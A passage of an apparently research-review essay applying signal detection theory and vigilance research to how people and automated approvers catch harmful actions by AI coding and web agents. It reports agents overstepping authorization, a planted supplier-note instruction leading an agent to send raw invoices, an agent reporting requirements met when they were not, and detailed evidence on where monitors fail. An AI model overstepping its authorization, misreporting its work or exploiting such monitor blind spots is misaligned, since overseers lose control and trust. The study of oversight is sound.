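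A person who relies on the alarm's silence in this way will miss most of the errors the alarm misses, even when following the best rule. The alarm's sensitivity is therefore important, and a person's detection rate when working alone doesn't apply when they work behind a classifier.

### Applying the theory to oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight depends on reliable error detection, and that researchers should ask separately what affects people's sensitivity and what affects their readiness to report an error. They point to features of the task, the system and the person that may change either.

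An experiment with 290 online participants suggests the distinction is useful in practice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked people whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received recommendations, so these participants accepted a theme on weaker evidence. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

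If the same happens in oversight, adding a recommendation to an approval request could change how often people object without making them better at recognizing harm, and choosing more expert reviewers would not prevent this. However, word puzzles are very different from shell commands, and each participant judged only 20 puzzles.

The false-alarm rates needed to separate the two causes are sometimes missing. Anthropic reports none for its paid testers, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognize the dangerous commands or were reluctant to object. The rate is also missing for a later change to the automatic approver. Anthropic gave the approver more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. More context should improve sensitivity, but a stricter threshold could also have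 produced some of the drop.

### When harmful and harmless actions look the same

An approver can have a high d′ on one set of actions and a d′ near zero on another. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's approver on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where similarly named jobs belong to other people. Of the actions that reached the classifier, 91 went beyond what the user had authorized, and it blocked 27 of them (30%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions (32%). These rates give a d′ of about −0.06 and a c of about 0.50, so the classifier did no better than blocking three in ten actions at random.

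Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they designed their requests to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling the targets apart requires knowing who owns which job, and the approver doesn't read the tool outputs that would contain that information. When the requests concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, the share of unauthorized actions blocked rose from 12% to 25%, but the share of authorized actions blocked also rose, from 9% to 35%. These percentages include file edits, which skip the classifier, but the pattern is what a lower criterion would produce without any gain in sensitivity.

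Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a test in which the text of a command doesn't show whether it is dangerous. They wrote 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command. Only the code that the command runs differs. For example, a deployment tool might copy files to a test server in both versions, but also erase a source file in the dangerous one. Anthropic's system, tested with an OpenAI model as the classifier, blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of their twins, so its d′ was 0.

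A stricter approver does no better under these conditions. TS-Guard, a model that scores the risk of tool calls, blocked 39% of all the commands in the test but only 8.8% of the harmful ones and 8.8% of their twins, so most of the commands it blocked were neither.

Wu and colleagues then tested their own approver, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins, for a d′ of about 3.3. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it received a prediction of the effects instead of a record, harm fell sharply, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The test included no attacker who tries to detect the isolated copy, and effects on outside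 systems can't be undone, so the method won't reveal every kind of harm. But the results show that an overseer can have a poor detection rate because it lacks information, which more caution wouldn't provide.

### Evidence in long transcripts

The basic theory assumes one decision about one piece of evidence. An overseer reading a long agent transcript makes many decisions, and its error rates depend on whether we count steps or whole runs. If the supervisor in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 17 opportunities to intervene, it would interrupt 58% of harmless runs. An overseer can therefore have a low false-alarm rate per step but a high one per run, and its d′ would also differ between the two.

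Harm can also arise from a series of steps that are each acceptable on their own. An agent might copy a password into a log file and later publish the log for an ordinary reason. An overseer who scores each action separately never sees a high score, so the test needs to define which step the overseer should have stopped.

An overseer may have to make more than one judgment about a single action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the approver treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. A single d′ combines the ability to recognize danger with the ability to recognize consent, so it doesn't show which one failed.

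### Disagreement about what is harmful

Langer and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure how well people detect unfairness until they have chosen a standard of fairness. The same goes for harm, and the same overseer can have different values of d′ under two reasonable standards.

Errors in the labels also limit the d′ a test can measure. Ji and colleagues used a language model to label actions and had 50 of the labels checked by a person, who agreed with 44 (88%). Suppose an overseer always judges correctly, but 12% of the labels in each category are wrong. The overseer's measured hit rate would be 88% and its false-alarm rate 12%, for a d′ of only 2.35. Agreement among the reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* was weaker still, so a low d′ on such actions may partly reflect unreliable labels.

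Cleaner labels would not settle every case, because some actions are only partly harmful. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the standard theory sorts every event into one of two non-overlapping categories. Their version lets an event belong partly to both. Deleting a branch that half the team still wanted could then count as partly harmful, and an overseer who allowed it would have made a smaller error than one who let the agent delete the whole repository.

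## Why people who monitor for rare errors miss more of them

The calculations so far use a constant detection rate for the overseer, but a person's detection rate can change within an hour. People who watch for rare events miss a larger share of them as time goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Even a rested person misses a larger share when the events are rarer, and people may check a machine less closely once it has proved reliable.

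### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights missed more of them as each flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter about alertness in tank crews, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which participants watched a six-inch pointer circle a blank white face. The pointer took one equal step every second, except that it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had to report these skips, which made up 1% of the movements. Some watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

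In Mackworth's results, published in 1948, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Many later studies with other tasks found a similar pattern. The decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Participants also miss many signals before their detection rate starts to fall. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, compares results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. The invented Agents A and B do equal harm at a detection rate of 80%, so a fall from 85% to 75% would change which agent does less harm.

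### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why detection falls. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people's criterion (c) became stricter while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. That year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a clear fall in sensitivity.

People's criterion for reporting a signal could become stricter because they learn how rare signals are. Participants often begin by expecting more signals than they will get, and they report fewer as they discover the true rate. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this account. Falling motivation could have a similar effect, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

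Sensitivity seems to fall only under some conditions. Parasuraman (1979) asked people to listen for a slightly louder tone, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the earlier ones. Their sensitivity (d′) fell when a tone came every two seconds, but not when one came every four. Sensitivity also stayed level at both speeds for people who listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate fell in all four conditions, which suggests that the criterion rose in each.

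See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more common than this. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ or a similar measure fell in the great majority of them, by an average of 0.73 standardized units. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that such losses occur because vigilance is hard mental work that uses up a limited resource. According to a rival theory, the resource stays the same size but shifts to unrelated thoughts.

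Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that many of the measured losses of sensitivity could be artefacts. Participants in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, so their false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall when they become more cautious. Suppose a person's sensitivity (d′) stays at 4 while their caution (c) rises from 1.5 to 2. Their hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and their true false-alarm rate falls from 0.02% to 0.003%. In a test with 400 harmless events, they will probably make no false alarms at either level of caution. The usual correction for a count of zero gives a false-alarm rate of 0.125% in both cases, so the calculated d′ falls from 3.5 to 3.0 even though the true d′ stays at 4.

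To test the objection, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When responses to the four-legged animals were compared with those to these similar words, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) also warns that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates. But Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked much of the older research, and *The vigilance decrement* also notes that nobody has ruled out losses of sensitivity in every task.

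Attention can also lapse completely, for example when someone daydreams. Standard signal detection theory doesn't account for such lapses, so they distort both of its measures, d′ and c. An overseer who stops 90% of harmful actions and blocks 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. If the overseer stops paying attention for a fifth of the decisions and approves all of those actions, the rates fall to 72% and 8%. The calculated d′ falls to 2.0 and c rises to 0.41, as if the overseer had become less perceptive and more reluctant to block actions.

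McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated the causes by varying signal strength. They plotted the share of "yes" responses against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it flatter. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals. They found evidence of all three changes among 99 young adults.

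Two larger analyses support only the changes in criterion and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* applied the same method to data from 553 people and found no loss of sensitivity. It suggests that McCarley and Yamani's result differed because their participants had to remember a standard, and their memory of it may have faded. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people under conditions meant to provoke a loss of sensitivity, with noisy images and 40 decisions a minute. It found decisive evidence against such a loss, and a reanalysis showed that an earlier finding of lost sensitivity came from a badly specified model. The evidence for stricter criteria and more frequent lapses is therefore fairly strong, while a loss of sensitivity may depend on fast tasks that burden memory.

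### What the cause means for a safety result

An evaluator who knows only that detection fell can't predict which errors a tired overseer will miss. Suppose an overseer gives each action a suspicion score and blocks any that score above 1. Harmless actions average 0, subtle errors 2 and blatant errors 4, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The table shows three changes that would each reduce detection of subtle errors from 84% to 50%.

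| | Subtle errors stopped | Blatant errors stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh overseer | 84% | 99.9% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion (threshold rises to 2) | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Lower sensitivity (errors average 1 and 2) | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| Lapses in 40% of decisions | 50% | 60% | 10% |

If an agent's errors are mostly blatant, such as deleting every branch on a shared server, a stricter criterion for flagging errors would hardly matter, but lapses in attention would let 40% of those errors through. A test with only subtle errors can't distinguish a stricter criterion from lapses, but adding a few errors that any attentive person would catch can reveal lapses.

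Lapses also need a different remedy, because neither a lower threshold nor better information about a command helps an overseer who isn't reading the requests.

### When errors are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how often targets appear, not on how long someone has been working. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

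If overseers of agents behaved in the same way, making an agent safer would also make its overseer less effective. Suppose 50 of an agent's every 100 actions are harmful and the overseer misses 7% of them. On average, 3.5 would get through. If only one in 100 were harmful and the overseer missed 30% of such actions, 0.3 would get through. A fiftyfold drop in harmful actions would therefore reduce the number that get through only about twelvefold.

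Many experiments have replicated the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared in 40% to 60% of trials with searches in which they appeared in at most 30%, and usually in 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change.

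The true average is probably smaller than the reported one. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and Caruso and colleagues had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Early laboratory studies of radiologists gave conflicting results about what rarity changed. But in the combined data, professionals did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise may offer little protection.

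People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers then look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to say that no target is present. A reviewer who expects a long transcript to be harmless might stop before reaching a harmful step.

The prevalence effect could explain part of the vigilance decrement. Participants in vigilance experiments often practise with frequent signals and then face rare ones, so some of their decline may come from learning that signals are now rarer. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of signals from 2% to 36%. People reported fewer signals and made fewer false alarms when signals were rare. Their criterion became slightly stricter over time, while d′ did not change.

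### Watching a reliable machine

Automation often changes a person's job from doing a task to watching a machine do it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that instruments may take over detection, but people still have to notice when the instruments fail.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this problem with a simple flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, which the researchers attributed to complacency. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures well in both conditions.

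The difference between the two experiments suggests that competing work affects how well people monitor. A person whose only job is to read an agent's requests resembles the volunteers who only monitored. A programmer who writes other code while the agent runs is closer to those who also had to fly the simulator, and may look away from the agent after coming to trust it somewhat. An evaluation that gives overseers no other work could therefore overstate how many errors they would catch in normal use.

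Checking a reliable system less often can be a sensible use of time. An overseer is complacent only if they check less often than they should, given how likely an error is and how much damage it would do.

### Whether a second checker helps

A second person may catch what the first one missed, but each may also take less care because the other is there. Experiments on rare targets have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including having two people search together, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the second searcher did not help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which a second searcher did help.

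Two people checking for errors can catch more than one person would, even if each becomes less careful. Suppose one person working alone catches 70% of errors. If two people miss errors independently, together they will catch more than 70% as long as each catches more than about 45%. If they tend to miss the same errors, a smaller drop in their individual detection rates would erase the pair's advantage.

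These experiments test whether a measure reduces the prevalence effect, which is a narrower question than most employers would ask. A measure can raise detection at every level of prevalence and still leave rare targets harder to find than common ones. Video recording of the searchers did this in one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite. A second checker could also be worth having without reducing the prevalence effect, though the extra labour may cost too much.

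### What restores detection

Breaks work well against the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break after the first half hour brought performance back to its original level. Much shorter breaks may be enough. Jenkins (1958) found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Mackworth also had some participants wait for a telephone message during a two-hour session. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when they got the call after an hour and were told to try harder. Other participants learned in advance that an aircraft would enter a danger zone and that they should then be especially alert. This warning made no difference, so the interruption may have helped the first group more than the encouragement did. Telling participants how well they were doing also reduced the decline in their performance.

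The prevalence effect is harder to remove. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed, such as making people wait before they answered or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Requiring people to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present, did eliminate the effect. But this method flags an item even in every harmless image, and when researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned. Rewards can help too, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence influenced people's searches more strongly than reward did.

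Only one of the seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried helped participants find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The method was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right.

Airports already use something similar, a system called Threat Image Projection that inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test, and a screener who misses too many in a month has to take more training. The system therefore measures each screener's detection rate during ordinary work, at least for the kinds of threat it inserts.

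Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve detection. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted Ts, with feedback after each, raised the share of trials with a T to 25%. The students then found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms did not increase.

A later experiment with 32 people used an eye tracker to find out why. Planted targets raised the hit rate on ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but didn't recognize did not change reliably. Participants inspected about as many items as before but looked earlier at those that resembled the planted targets.

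A drawback of this guidance is that planting one kind of target may not help people find other kinds. In an experiment with two kinds of target, participants who saw only one kind among the planted items became better at finding that kind but not the other. If the same is true of overseeing agents, planting requests to delete files might not help overseers notice a request that would publish private data.

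*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted cases might still be useful where a second person is unavailable.

### How far this applies to reading an agent's proposals

The time limits in vigilance experiments make them a poor match for approval requests. Mackworth's pointer skipped in a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it, but an approval request usually stays on the screen until someone answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tasks and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. Sensitivity fell most clearly when events came about every two seconds, far faster than anyone can read shell commands. But people also adopt stricter criteria at slower speeds, and an inattentive person can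 approve a waiting request without reading it.

Most vigilance research also uses simple sights and sounds, and results for symbols and numbers are inconsistent. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley had 180 people act as cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four readings of network activity and judged whether they came from normal or malicious traffic. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, the hit rate fell by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Lapses rose from 5% to 7% of decisions, but participants also became better at estimating the average of the readings, which partly offset the lapses.

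The experiment is closer to overseeing an agent than a clock test is, but a fifth of its trials showed malicious traffic and the session was short. We can't infer from it what would happen over an afternoon in which one request in 1,000 is harmful. Some older studies used complex displays for several hours and found little or no decline in detection, although participants missed many signals throughout. An overseer's detection rate may therefore be steady but low.

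The prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the images stayed on the screen until participants answered, and rare targets were still hard to find. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without time limits. The effect also appears in realistic tasks such as reading mammograms and spotting road hazards, and in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

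These tasks are mostly visual, and judgment may work differently. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. When members of one category became rarer, participants widened it to include items they would previously have left out. An overseer who has seen only harmless commands for an hour might likewise begin to object to slightly unusual ones.

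Feedback seems to determine which way people shift. In the combined search studies, the criterion tightened more when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In other experiments, on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with such feedback. Overseers of agents seldom learn whether each decision was right, so laboratory studies that provide this feedback may overstate the effect on them. But overseers do notice that nothing goes wrong after most approvals, and this may teach them, much as feedback does, that harm is rare.

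## How many agent errors people catch

Laboratory studies suggest that people will miss many rare errors, but they don't show what share of an AI agent's errors people would stop. Several recent experiments have measured that share with people who supervise agents or judge their requests. Average detection rates range from about one error in seven to three in four.

### One dangerous command per session

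Anthropic reported the largest experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

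The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers blocked.

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
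| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the approver caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the approver's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the approver's 116 misses instead of 6. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the approver objected would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers would have added almost nothing as a second check, though a more attentive person might add more.

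Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The approver's rate stayed the same. The testers' drop resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show that any individual became less vigilant. People who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

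Even if the decline is real, it has little effect on the share of harmful commands that get through. When detection falls from 17% to 5%, that share rises from 83% to 95%, an increase of about a seventh. If a vigilant overseer's detection rate fell by the same 12 percentage points, from 90% to 78%, the share would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′). In everyday use, people reject 3% of the agent's permission prompts. If the testers blocked 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor. If they blocked only 0.1%, their d′ would be about 2.0, and their low detection rate would come mostly from reluctance to block prompts.

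The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose work is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making the automatic approver the default for many users. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but it might be smaller for developers with something at stake.

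### What an approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits. Anthropic thinks that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful prompts people catch. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who makes no mistakes approves 99.9% of prompts, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who reads none of them.

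The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users object when they read something closely. But they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work, so it doesn't show that users trust the agent or would want it to act without asking.

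People's own accounts support the suspicion that many don't read the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tests a system for managing an agent's permissions, surveyed its 16 participants. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

An "Always Allow" setting stops later prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. These choices lower q, the share of harmful actions that reach the overseer, rather than the detection rate, d. An experiment that makes participants answer every prompt will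 therefore overstate how much protection people provide in everyday use.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, assessing how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic approver. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmful actions the agent attempted, so they aren't detection rates.

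### Silent and visible defects in code

People reviewing finished code, unlike those approving commands, can run tests and ask questions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, in two others. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants couldn't continue until the checks passed, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

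One task was to total each gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%; a 72nd attempt had no usable result. The rate varied greatly by task. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. The function used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

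Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified visible failures, but they give no detection rate. Even a high rate would be weak evidence of vigilance, because the automatic checks found the defect and the comment described it, leaving the participants to repair the code.

People were poor judges of whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) in which a silent defect survived, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they hadn't, although some of the difference must be time spent making the repair.

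Most participants did check the code in some way. The table shows how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
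| Participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

A common generic check was to ask the agent whether its code was correct. This looks like oversight in a session log, but the person may add no judgment of their own. Counting any check as oversight would credit participants in 65 of the 71 attempts, more than twice the number that ended with a repair.

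Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results.

Detection also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had performed, and some said afterwards that this made them suspicious. Participants were no more likely to check the code in the second round, but they recognized the defect more often. Practice may have helped too. The first-round figure is probably closer to the detection rate of someone with no particular reason to expect a silent defect.

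### Detection after a visible failure

A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next task. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect.

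These numbers come from 12 people in the first group and six in the second. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 29% to 71% and 0% to 41%, so they overlap. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

The proposed explanation also doesn't fully fit the results. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure raised their attention only temporarily, detection should have returned to roughly 39%, but it fell to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, or the six people in the second group did badly for some other reason.

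### Judging a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a system that lets people supervise an agent as it uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website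 and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process. But each summary came with different questions, some of which may have been harder than others.

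In the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the standard display. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and used each interface for four. Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. They also rejected two correct answers with the standard interface and none with the new one, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

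Participants found errors faster with the new interface than with the old one, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new interface's green ticks contributed to this, because a tick appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't.

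### When the request hides the harm

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge requests whose harm may depend on earlier steps. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called *report.csv*. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor, whom the user has approved as a recipient.

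In the experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, each offering more help than the one before. The table adds the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from the pooled rates.

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 s |
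| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 s |

Participants with more information told harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately, and they also objected more readily. They stopped 76% of harmful requests, compared with 45% for participants who saw only the short description. If the short-description group had objected often enough to match the other group's false-alarm rate of 14.2%, it would have stopped about 57%. Greater caution can therefore explain the rise from 45% to 57%, and the rest reflects a better ability to tell the requests apart.

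There is only weak evidence that the last change, from the full log to the statement of the combined effect, reduced harmful approvals. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

People without technical training face a similar problem with everyday assistants. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions the agent attempted went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

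The rate varied widely between actions. Of these participants, 79% stopped the agent from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome such a call, so some of the apparent misses are disagreements about what the agent should do.

Disagreement doesn't explain every approval, though. Yan asked participants beforehand how they wanted an assistant to handle particular actions. Another group of 35 then wrote general rules, most of which required the agent to ask before acting. The agent asked people in this group 56 times to approve an unrequested action that the same person had earlier said it should never take, and they approved it 24 times. They may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, or they may have stopped applying their own standards.

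An agent can also direct its overseer's attention away from a problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of an agent using websites designed to manipulate visitors. Everyone avoided the false urgency trick, but only 25% avoided a page that made registration look compulsory. These rates include tricks that the agent avoided without help, so they overstate what the overseers caught.

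The same people also did tasks of this kind alone. They avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when overseeing an agent, four equally often and two less often, with about 11 people in each comparison. But they reported noticing fewer tricks as overseers, and several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Participants often protected themselves by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which wouldn't help against a manipulation that leaves the agent's behaviour looking normal.

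Detection can be lower still when an attacker has compromised the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed.

### Why the rates differ

The table compares the experiments in which people had to accept or reject an agent's actions or work.

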